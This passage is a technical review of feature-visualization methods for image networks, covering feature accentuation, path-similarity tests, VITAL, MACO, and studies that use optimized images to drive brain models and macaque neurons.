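| 0.1 | (5.9, 10.05) | 26 | 23% |

In every row, though, 80% of the increase over the photograph comes from the second route. The penalty limits how far the image moves but doesn't change the direction it moves in. At λ = 5, the image is mostly natural because it is still mostly the original photograph.

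The published formula uses the plain distance. In this linear example, the image would then stay unchanged for any λ above √5 (about 2.24) and change without limit for any λ below it. Real units are not linear, so intermediate results exist, but only within a certain range of λ. Above that range, the researchers could not tell the result from the photograph, and below it, the penalty made no visible difference. They accentuated 50 photographs in Inception-V1 and in VGG11, another convolutional network, and found that the range differed between the networks but barely varied between photographs.

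### Where to measure the distance

Penalizing the pixel-by-pixel distance between images works badly. Take three gray images: one with every pixel at 0.40, one with every pixel at 0.50, and one with stripes that alternate between the two values. The squared difference per pixel is 0.01 between the plain images but only 0.005 between the striped image and either of them, so by this measure the striped image lies between the other two. But it is the only one with edges, and the early layers of a network respond to edges, so in those layers it is far from both. A pixel penalty therefore does little to discourage faint patterns, and *Feature Accentuation* reports that they spread across the whole picture.

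Faint patterns in an image can have large effects inside a network. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) gives examples from a model that predicts the responses of brain regions from the activations of an image network. An imperceptible change to a photograph that the model had ranked among the most exciting for a region greatly shifted the predicted response. An image optimized from a photograph may therefore not be processed along the same pathway as the photograph, even if the two are close in pixels.

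A penalty on late layers has the opposite weakness. Many changes to an image barely affect these layers' activations, so the optimizer can add new features all over the picture without raising the penalty much. The researchers got the best results with early layers and used the first of Inception-V1's nine Inception modules for their main experiment.

### How natural the accentuated images are

For the path similarity test, *Feature Accentuation* accentuated each of its 1,751 photographs toward the photograph's own class for 100 steps, with λ set to 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10. It averaged Pearson's correlation over pairs of images and over layers, and grouped the layers into ten bins to show how similarity varied with depth. Conventional visualizations scored low in most layers, as they had for Geirhos and colleagues, but the accentuated images were on average more similar to photographs of the class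 than those photographs were to one another. The paper calls these images "supernatural". On the normalized scale of Geirhos and colleagues, the accentuated images would score above 1, by an amount that depends on how similar photographs of different classes are.

The results for different values of λ are the most direct evidence on the role of optimization. At λ = 0, the image still starts from a photograph and goes through the same crops and noise, but no penalty keeps it close to that photograph. Its activations drifted away from natural ones, toward something like those of a conventional visualization. Moderate penalties gave much higher scores. The strongest penalties gave excellent scores in the early layers but lower scores in the later ones. Applying the penalty at a different layer made little difference, though results were slightly worse for the first convolution and for a module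 near the output.

So starting from a photograph is not enough to keep activations natural, and unconstrained optimization can make them unnatural within 100 steps. The penalized runs suggest that an optimizer can raise a class score while keeping activations close to natural ones. Together, these results suggest that conventional visualizations have unusual activations in this network mainly because the optimization is unconstrained, not because the images are optimized. The starting point may still matter. At learning rates that suit optimization from noise, the first steps could change the photograph so much that the penalty never brought the image back close to it. A run from noise with the same penalty would better separate the effect of the starting point from that of the penalty.

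*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) addresses the same question with images that start from a white canvas. The optimizer adds sparse edits until an image encoder (a network that turns a picture into a vector) places the canvas close to a chosen photograph. When the edited canvas was blended with the photograph, the similarity often dropped sharply after a little of the photograph was added, and recovered only as the photograph became dominant. If the canvas were a weak version of the photograph, the similarity should have stayed high. The paper concludes that the encoder can reach the same output by a sparse route and by a natural one. The blending test does not establish this, because mixing may simply spoil a delicate pattern, and a blend of two photographs of the same object might also score lower than either. But the result fits the view that free optimization finds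 images that are not intermediate steps toward a photograph.

### What a score above the natural level means

An image can be closer to the photographs of a class than they are to one another without being a typical photograph. Take the earlier invented layer in which a general part accounts for 20% of the variance, a class part for 10% and individual details for 70%, so that two photographs of the same class have a correlation of 0.30. Now multiply the class part of one photograph by k and leave the rest alone. Its correlation with the others becomes

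(0.2 + 0.1k) / √(0.9 + 0.1k²).

Doubling the class part raises the correlation to 0.35. The correlation peaks at 0.38 when the class part is 4.5 times its natural strength, a level that no photograph reaches in this model. Halving the strength of individual details, with the class part at its natural strength, raises the correlation to 0.44. A "supernatural" score could therefore come from exaggerating the class part or from weakening individual details. This fits the researchers' observation that the images with good class scores did not follow their starting photographs especially faithfully and seemed to use pathways found in other photographs of the class.

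The natural level of similarity is easy to reach. A photograph that the program returned unchanged would match it exactly, on average, because it is one of the photographs that define that level. The test leaves out each accentuated image's similarity to its own starting photograph, but the image also inherits that photograph's similarity to the rest of the class, which no exclusion can remove. Anyone repeating the test should report how much the class score rose alongside the similarity, because an image that barely changed can pass without testing the effect of optimization.

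Another test in the same paper shows how much the photograph contributes. The researchers replaced more and more of the network's weights with random values, each time accentuating a photograph of a junco, a small bird. With some layers randomized, the image moved toward seemingly random targets, but with more, the penalty outweighed everything else and the photograph stopped changing. The output was then perfectly realistic even though the network had lost most of what it had learned.

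### Layers that nobody penalized

A good path similarity score is open to objection because the method partly optimizes for it, to a degree that depends on the layer. At the first Inception module, the penalty compares the activations directly, so high similarity there shows little more than that the optimization worked. Near the output, the built-in similarity comes mainly from the objective's other term, whose pull toward the class unit's weights creates some similarity by itself.

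The eight modules after the first aren't penalized directly, but the penalty still affects them because everything they compute passes through the first module. Similar activations in that module don't guarantee similar activations later, since small differences can grow from layer to layer, as they do in adversarial examples. The least circular part of the result is a good score in the middle of the network, before optimizing for the class unit starts to shape the activations. This is also the most relevant part, because conventional visualizations already fail there.

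Even in those layers, the correlation compares whole images, and an accentuated image is mostly the original photograph. In the two-route example, (1.0, 0.25) has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the typical photograph, compared with 0.50 for the strongest input of length 1. The similarity is high even though the second route supplied four fifths of the gain. A stricter test would subtract the starting photograph's activation vector from the accentuated image's. It would then compare this difference with the differences between photographs that excite the unit strongly and photographs that excite it weakly. That would show whether the extra activation arises in the same way as when one photograph excites the unit more than another.

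Accentuated images can also mislead readers about what the network detected in the original. When the researchers accentuated a photograph of an iguana toward the classes it inhibited most, the picture acquired features of a school bus. A reader could easily conclude that the network had detected something like a bus in the iguana, which it had not. To prevent this, the researchers added a mask that hides the regions to which the unit did not respond in the original, but the regions left visible can still contain features that the original lacked.

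### Matching distributions instead of maximizing

Instead of maximizing activation, VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, adjusts an image until each channel in several layers has the same distribution of activations as it has for a set of reference photographs. The references for a class unit are 50 random photographs of the class, while those for a hidden unit are the patches of training photographs that activate it most.

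The program sorts the values in a channel from lowest to highest for each reference photograph and averages the sorted lists. Suppose the average for a channel with four positions is (0, 0, 1, 3) and the current image gives (2, 5, 0, 4). The program assigns the target 3 to the highest value, 1 to the next and 0 to the other two, giving targets of (0, 3, 0, 1) in the original order. The mean squared difference is (4 + 4 + 0 + 9)/4 = 4.25, and gradient steps reduce it. Matching these targets discourages repeated motifs, because an image that gave 3 at all four positions would have too many high values. The method does not specify which positions should have the high values.

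For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues use relevance propagation to weight each activation by its relevance to the target. In one of their examples, a unit responds to animals' ears. Its inputs include a channel active on the ears and another active on the background. Only the first is relevant, but matching raw activations would reproduce both.

They compared VITAL with the Fourier method, MACO and DeepInversion. Like VITAL, DeepInversion uses statistics of natural activations, but it also maximizes the class score. They recorded whether ResNet-50, the network they had optimized the images for, classified them as intended. They also classified the images with CLIP, which had not been used to make them.

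| Method | ResNet-50 chooses the class | CLIP chooses the class |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.30% | 6.73% |
| MACO | 29.43% | 12.87% |
| DeepInversion | 100.00% | 29.90% |
| VITAL | 99.90% | 66.62% |

CLIP correctly classified 69.11% of ordinary photographs and a slightly smaller share of VITAL's images. In the map of ResNet-50's second-to-last layer, the Fourier images of five dog breeds had collapsed to a point away from the photographs, but VITAL's images fell in the center of the right clusters. DeepInversion's images also fell in the right clusters, although the dogs in them were hard to recognize.

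Much of this follows from VITAL's objective, which matches the distribution of values in the last block of ResNet-50. The second-to-last layer contains the average of each channel in that block. If the match is perfect, each average equals the mean over the 50 reference photographs, so the image lies at the center of its references in that layer, whatever it looks like. Its class score is a weighted sum of those averages plus a constant, so it equals the mean score of the references. An accuracy of nearly 100% and a place in the middle of the cluster therefore show that the optimization succeeded, but reveal little about how the network produces those values. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that another of their measures, which compares images in the same layer, is aligned with their objective. The CLIP result is not circular in this way, but it concerns what the picture looks like and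 doesn't show how ResNet-50 processes it.

Neither the paper nor its appendices includes a path similarity test. One would be worth running because VITAL's images would not automatically pass. Two channels with activations (0, 0, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 0, 0) have identical distributions but a correlation of −0.67 when compared position by position. VITAL also matches each channel separately, so an image could have natural amounts of fur and eyes but combine them at positions not found in any photograph. The researchers found that matching only the first and last of ResNet-50's five blocks was enough for high-quality images. A replication could match only those two blocks and measure path similarity in the three between them, which would serve as held-out layers.

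### When realism hides what a unit uses

VITAL's basic version for class units contains no term for the class unit, which affects the result only through the label used to select the reference photographs. For the imagined "cow" unit that responds only to grass, VITAL would still produce an image of a cow, because the reference photographs contain cows and other units respond to them. *Feature Visualization* lists misleading correlations as the risk of strong regularization, and this risk is inherent in VITAL's method.

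Adding relevance weights reduces the problem but makes the picture less complete. For the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the unweighted image shows the whole mushroom, while the weighted one shows mainly the cap. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between being easy for people to interpret and being faithful to the network's reasoning. The difference suggests that the stem in the unweighted image came from the photographs and had little to do with the network's decision.

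They also added photographs of other classes to the references. With 20 added, CLIP recognized only 47.30% of the images, while ResNet-50 still assigned 99.93% to the intended class. The references therefore affect what the images show in ways that can't be detected from the target network's classifications.

The same concern applies to comparisons between methods. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) introduced MACO in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They left every method with a learned model of natural images out of their comparison, because such methods would "inevitably" win on measures of realism. They also found that removing MACO's crops, noise and transparency mask on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, raised the class score from 5.12 to 11.7 but took the images farther from photographs in the network's intermediate layers.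 They warn that a visualization may have to be unnatural to expose a spurious feature. *Feature Accentuation* repeats the warning about its own penalty.

More realistic images do not always produce weaker activation, however. Across 90 hidden units of ResNet-50, Fourier visualizations activated the units more strongly than the most exciting photographs in about 31% of comparisons, while VITAL's images did so in about 56%. Activation maximization was evidently not finding the images that excite these units most, and guidance from photographs helped. But an image that excites a unit strongly and contains natural features may still include features that the unit ignores.

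### Checks that do not reward closeness

A fairer test would use something that the optimizer was not trying to satisfy. Fel and colleagues showed their images to six other classifiers, which recognized between 82% and 97% of the MACO images made for a ResNet, compared with 20% to 64% of the Fourier images. MACO constrains only the strength of the waves, which does not guarantee this result, so the result suggests that the images contain more of what different networks recognize in common. These rates are hard to reconcile with the 29.43% that Görgün and colleagues measured for MACO on the network that produced the images. The versions of ResNet and the sets of classes differed, so neither figure describes the method in general.

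*Feature Accentuation* instead tested people, using 50 units in the middle of Inception-V1. For each unit, participants saw an explanation of why a photograph excited it, then chose which of two similar pictures would also excite it. The 298 participants chose correctly in 58.4% of cases when the explanation was an accentuated photograph, 55.9% when it was the photograph that excited the unit most, and 50.3% when there was no explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage for accentuation (p = 0.021), though each average had a standard error of about five points. At best, the accentuated images helped a little with photographs that were unusual for the unit.

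In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded from macaque inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. They fitted weighted sums of a network's activations to predict each recording site's response to 800 photographs. They then accentuated ten photographs in 11 graded steps to raise or lower the predicted response, and showed the resulting images to the monkey the next day. A standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one had predicted responses to photographs about equally well, but they differed in how well they predicted responses to the accentuated images.

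| Network | First monkey | Second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.470 | 0.308 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.855 | 0.711 |

The figures are mean correlations between predicted and recorded responses at five sites in each animal. In both animals, the standard network's images produced much less of the intended effect, although they too had started from photographs. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports the same pattern with five macaques and ten networks. Images from adversarially trained networks looked more like shapes, while images from the other networks looked more like textures.

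A real neuron can ignore a feature that photographs contain, such as the texture of fur, so an image that fails to control the neuron has not necessarily taken an unnatural path through the ResNet. But Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, give an explanation that closely resembles the two-route example. Fine patterns vary little in photographs, so fitting a model to photographs hardly constrains the weights on those patterns. Errors in these weights barely affect the predictions, but synthesis changes the image in the direction of the weights, including their errors. They propose keeping accentuation within the range of natural variation.

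In the two-route example, a penalty could do this by weighting movement more heavily in directions in which photographs rarely vary. If the penalty is still 5 per squared unit of movement in x₁ but 100 in x₂, the image goes from (0.9, 0.05) to (1.0, 0.06). The activation rises only to 1.12, and 83% of the increase comes from the first route, compared with 20% under the uniform penalty. A viewer would then learn little from the image about the second route, even though the unit is twice as sensitive to it.

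## What an extreme image can say about a unit's ordinary function

A feature visualization shows something that could excite a unit, but researchers usually want to know what excites it in photographs, since the network was built to handle those.

For a simple unit, the difference depends on how much each pattern varies across photographs. Take u = a + 2b again, and suppose a and b vary independently across photographs, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.02. A typical change in a moves u by 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, while a typical change in b moves it by 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, so a accounts for about 96% of the variance in u. The visualization depends only on the weights, 1 and 2, so it shows mostly b and can't show which pattern matters more on photographs.

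People often infer that a unit responds to fur in photographs because an optimized image showing fur excites it strongly. This inference can be wrong even if the image does show fur. Optimized fur may reach the unit by a different route from photographed fur, as the low path similarity in most of Inception-V1 suggests for class units. The image may also activate the unit far more strongly than photographs do, in a range where the unit behaves differently. Correcting one of these problems does not correct the other. In the two-route example, stopping the optimizer at the photograph's activation level did not change the optimized image's route.

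### How far visualizations exceed photographs

Visualizations usually excite units much more strongly than photographs do. In a ResNet-50, this gap was reliable enough for Geirhos and colleagues to exploit. They gave each unit in one layer an extra term that stays at zero unless the activation rises above anything they had recorded on photographs. The extra terms did nothing on photographs, so the network's accuracy did not change. During activation maximization, however, they switched on and determined the image, so all 512 units in the layer produced nearly the same visualization.

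An invented unit shows how this works. Let s be the amount of the unit's own pattern in an image and t the amount of a planted pattern, and let the unit compute

u = s + ReLU(s + 10t − 5).

Suppose no photograph has s above 4 or t above 0.05. The second term is then zero on every photograph. An optimizer that starts from a blank image raises only s at first, because adding a little of the planted pattern has no effect. Once s passes 5, each unit of t adds 10 to the activation and each unit of s adds only 2, so the planted pattern soon dominates. An optimizer that stopped at s = 4 would not find the planted pattern. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that stopping at a threshold might defeat their trick, but expect a manipulator could adapt it.

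Ordinary networks have no planted terms, but some of their many ReLUs may stay at zero on nearly all photographs. A very strong activation could turn these ReLUs on, so that signals pass through them.

The ranges lie closer together in the adversarially trained ResNet-50, so Geirhos and colleagues had to base its threshold on the 99th percentile of activations on photographs instead of the maximum. As a result, the extra terms sometimes switched on for photographs, but this lowered the network's accuracy only slightly, from 63.92% to 63.78%.

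Some optimized images activate a unit no more strongly than some photographs do. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a search for images that differ as much as possible from a starting image while still exciting the unit. Most of the images it found produced activations within the top 0.1% of responses to natural images. It is therefore safer to measure the gap in activation between optimized and natural images for a particular unit and optimization method than to assume one.

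*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) provides a recent example of a large gap. Bladon and Bent optimized images for a network that predicts how regions of the human brain respond to video. One target was the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects.

| Image | Predicted response of the face area |
|---|---|
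| Random noise (average of five) | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | +0.039 |
| Portrait photograph | +0.080 |
| Optimized image | +0.339 |

The predicted response to the optimized image was about four times that to the photograph, or 3.6 times when both are measured from the response to noise. Bladon and Bent tested only one photograph, so another might have come closer to the optimized image's response. These figures are the model's predictions, not brain measurements.

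A strong response did not guarantee a clear picture. Allowing color raised the predicted response only from 0.339 to 0.343, but it covered the face in fine texture that Bladon and Bent consider adversarial. The image with the highest response was also not clearly the most face-like of the five they made. They recommend choosing a representative image by looking at several. This gives a more readable picture, but a researcher who picks the most face-like image can't treat the resemblance as evidence that the region prefers faces.

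Bladon and Bent also targeted a region that responds to movement. Their program could produce only still images, and it made one with sharp streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph. The predicted response to it was 0.490. They suggest that the model responds to signs of motion in still pictures, but they can't separate this from a response to motion itself. A still image could not have shown the region's main function, however strongly the model responded to it.

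### How much of a unit's activity is extreme

Extreme activations would be a good guide to a unit's ordinary function if they supplied most of its output. *Curve Detectors* examines this for unit 379 in the fifth layer of Inception-V1. The unit is active in only 11% of cases across the dataset, and its positive activations roughly follow an exponential distribution, so strong ones are rare. In such a distribution, a fraction e⁻ᵏ of the positive activations exceed k times their mean, and these supply (k + 1)e⁻ᵏ of the total positive activation.

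| Activations above | Share of positive activations | Share of total activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times the mean | 18% | 49% |
| 3 times the mean | 5% | 20% |
| 5 times the mean | 0.7% | 4% |

About half of the unit's total activation therefore comes from values below 1.7 times its mean. An explanation that holds only at the top of the range would leave most of the unit's output unexplained. Total activation is an imperfect measure of importance, though, because some later operations, such as max pooling, pass on only the largest value in an area.

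Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the article, sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the unit's activations, to find out what the weaker activations represent. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the visualization. Weaker ones tended to come from curves that were too flat, at the wrong angle or broken by a corner. Together, good and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's average activation.

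The article attributes the rest to labeling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. The contributions of units in the previous layer partly support this, since they revealed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labeled as unrelated. The visualization was therefore a good guide to much of this unit's ordinary range. But establishing this took hundreds of photographs, and the article says there is "no substitute" for looking at how a unit responds to the dataset.

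### The case for extreme images

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, argue that a visualization establishes a causal link, because the program added everything in the image to make the unit respond more. They see photographs as a way to test how the unit behaves in practice and whether it also responds to something else. On this view, a visualization shows what could excite a unit, but was not meant to show on its own how the unit behaves in practice.

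A route that excites the unit is a real cause of its activation, even if photographs rarely use it. In the two-route example, adding 0.2 of b's pattern to a typical photograph raises the activation from 1.0 to 1.4. A researcher who studied only ordinary photographs might never notice this effect, because b barely varies in them, but it could matter a great deal when the network receives cartoons, damaged images or pictures designed to fool it. *Feature Visualization* likewise cautions that methods based on a dataset may be less helpful for understanding how a network will behave on different data.

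An extreme activation does not always require a bizarre image. *Curve Detectors* tested units on simple curves drawn by a computer program, without using gradients. The best drawings raised activations as much as 24 standard deviations above the dataset average, and they had the same angle and curvature as the visualization. A clean curve may be a better example of what the unit detects than a cluttered photograph. However, tiny changes in angle or curvature sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations, so even these well-understood units respond in ways that a single image would not reveal.

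Optimized images can also have effects outside the model used to make them. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) optimized images to maximize the predicted responses of five brain regions, then showed them to people in a scanner. Four of the regions responded more strongly to images made for them than to images made for the other regions. The difference was statistically significant for three regions in one participant but only for the face area in another. These images contained something that excites the regions, but the experiment doesn't show that everyday scenes excite them in the same way.

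Visualizations are also useful for suggesting hypotheses. Many of the photographs that most excite unit 379 show clocks, so someone who looked only at photographs might conclude that it detects clocks. The visualization shows a curve, which suggests that the unit may respond to the curve instead. Comparing its responses to photographs of curves without clocks and of clocks without the right curve would test this. The hypothesis can be useful even if the optimized image excited the unit through an unusual pathway, because the test on photographs would show whether the visualization was misleading.

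### The charge that the image is unrepresentative

A common criticism of activation maximization is that the strongest pattern can hide others. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* gives the example of a feature that produces only 70% of the maximum activation. Suppose that stripes give a unit an activation of 10 and dots give it 7, but dots are ten times as common in photographs. Dots then produce seven times as much total activation as stripes, yet activation maximization would still tend to produce stripes. Generating several different visualizations at once may reveal the dots, but not how common they are.

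An image that maximizes a unit's activation also doesn't show what lowers it. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes neurons in the monkey visual system that are active even at rest, and that some features excite and others suppress. The researchers ran 1.2 million photographs through a model of each neuron to find the ones that would excite it most and least. They say that looking only at the most exciting photographs would capture only half of these neurons' operating range. Unit 379 is similar before its ReLU, where its most negative values come from curves more than 45 degrees from its preferred angle. A researcher can also generate an image that minimizes the activation, but the two extreme images still don't show what produces the values in between.

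Geirhos and colleagues give a mathematical version of this objection. They prove that knowing a function's maximum and minimum, and where they occur, does not generally determine its other values, even if the function is known to be a neural network.

*Exemplary Natural Images* tested whether people can predict a unit's behavior from the images, which is a separate, practical question. Participants picked which of two photographs activated a unit more strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images as a guide and 92% with natural ones, and differing pathways might explain the gap. Each pair contrasted photographs from opposite extremes of the unit's range, which made the task easier.

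*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested more directly the claim that visualizations isolate causes. Participants saw a photograph that strongly excited a unit, along with two copies in which a square covered different areas, and had to choose the copy that would excite the unit more. Visualizations should be especially helpful in this task if they separate causes from things that merely accompany them.

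Participants chose correctly 67% of the time with visualizations, 66% to 67% with photographs or other kinds of image, and 60% with no guide at all. Visualizations helped a little, but no more than photographs did. The experiment measured what people could learn from the images, so a visualization might still contain causal information that participants failed to use. But visualizations are much less useful as explanations if people can't use that information.

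### Why photographs pass the path check

The usual alternative to optimized visualizations is to show the photographs that excite a unit most. Geirhos and colleagues point out that these would pass the path check by definition, because they are natural images.

However, the photographs that excite a unit most are not a random sample. Suppose an unusual photograph has a = 0.9 and b = 0.3. It excites the two-route unit to 1.5, with 40% of that coming from b, while a typical photograph excites it to 1.0, with 10% from b. Choosing photographs by their activation therefore favors those with unusually high b, for the same reason that the optimizer favors b. These photographs still excite the unit through routes that occur in nature, but perhaps not in the usual proportions. A sample from the whole range of activations would be more representative.

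Passing the check is also not enough. For the imagined "cow" unit that responds only to grass, the most exciting photographs would pass just as a realistic visualization of cows on grass would, and they could equally convince a reader that the unit detects cows. Edited photographs can settle the matter by varying the animal and the background separately. With invented activations, the result might be:

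| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| No cow | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Grass raises the activation by 0.9 whether or not a cow is present, and the cow adds only 0.1. Path similarity could not reveal this, because it does not show which part of the picture produced the target's response.

An unconstrained visualization starts from noise, and adding a cow would probably do little to increase the unit's activation, so the optimizer would probably fill the image with something like grass. That image could fail the path check and still show what the unit detects more accurately than the photographs that pass. A failed check is therefore a reason not to rely on a visualization to explain how the network processes photographs, but some hypotheses drawn from the image may still be right.

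Someone who controls the network can also manipulate which photographs activate a unit most. Geirhos and colleagues explain that lowering the threshold of their added terms, for example to the 95th percentile of activations on photographs, would let a planted pattern determine the top photographs. They cite other work that changed a network's top photographs without changing its visualizations. Both photographs and visualizations can therefore mislead an outside auditor who has no reason to trust the network's developer.

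### Units with straighter optimization paths

Even if a unit's maximum is generally a poor guide to the rest of its behavior, it may be a better guide for simple units. Geirhos and colleagues tested a version of this idea on 84 units in Inception-V1. An earlier experiment had measured how well people could use each unit's visualizations to tell which photographs excited it strongly and which excited it least.

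For each unit, Geirhos and colleagues started from 20 of its most exciting photographs and ran activation maximization for 512 steps. They calculated the angle between the gradients at each pair of consecutive steps. If a unit responds linearly, its gradient never changes direction, so the angle is zero. They then averaged the angles over the 20 photographs and compared the averages with the scores from the human experiment.

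Units whose gradients turned less at the start of the optimization tended to be easier for people to interpret (r = −0.36, p = .001). The correlation is modest, with the amount of turning accounting for about 13% of the variance in interpretability ranks. It weakened when Geirhos and colleagues included the whole path instead of only the first few steps.

A second, global measure was how far each intermediate image lay from a straight line between the starting photograph and the final visualization, as a fraction of that line's length. It had almost no correlation with interpretability (0.02, p = 0.86). Geirhos and colleagues describe the evidence as very preliminary and suggest training networks to have straighter paths, to see whether their units become easier to interpret.

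The early correlation may arise because the first steps stay close to a photograph. If the gradient hardly turns there, the changes that excite the unit near the photograph may also excite it farther away, which makes the final image more informative about the starting point. But a straight path doesn't guarantee that the final image excites the unit through the same route as natural images. The two-route unit's gradient is (1, 2) everywhere, so its path is straight, yet its visualization gives the wrong impression of how the unit responds to typical photographs.

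### Exploring with visualizations and confirming with other evidence

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore but not to confirm, and always combining them with other methods, including photographs.

The work on curve detectors is a good model for this. Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence, only one of which is feature visualization. Photographs from across the activation range show what activates the units in practice. Drawn curves test the effect of angle and curvature without the other details in a photograph, and rotating a photograph shows one unit's response fading as its neighbor's grows. The researchers also traced the connections from earlier layers, checked how later units use the curve detectors, and set weights by hand to build an imitation that behaved much like the original.

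Tracing the connections is especially valuable because it gives direct evidence about the pathway. In this case, the largest weights formed an understandable method for detecting curves. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second method, but they found many smaller weights whose role they didn't understand. Optimization might produce an image that relies on these weights even if they have little effect on the unit's response to photographs, so it would be worth measuring how much they contribute to the visualization.

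This much work may be impractical for units deeper in the network. A reasonable minimum is to write down what the visualization suggests about the unit, then test that prediction on photographs not used to form it. These should include photographs that activate the unit weakly, moderately and strongly, as well as edited ones that separate the suspected cause from what usually appears with it. The researcher should also report the visualization's activation alongside the highest and typical activations for photographs, so readers can see how far it lies outside the ordinary range.

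Geirhos and colleagues also ask anyone who proposes a new visualization method to run their path check on it. A method still needs this check even if its images look more natural. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the hand-designed constraints meant to exclude "fooling" images may introduce biases. VITAL, from Görgün and colleagues, is an obvious candidate for the check. Even if a method passes, its images still need a test like the one with the cow and the grass. Images from a method that fails can still suggest what to look for in photographs.
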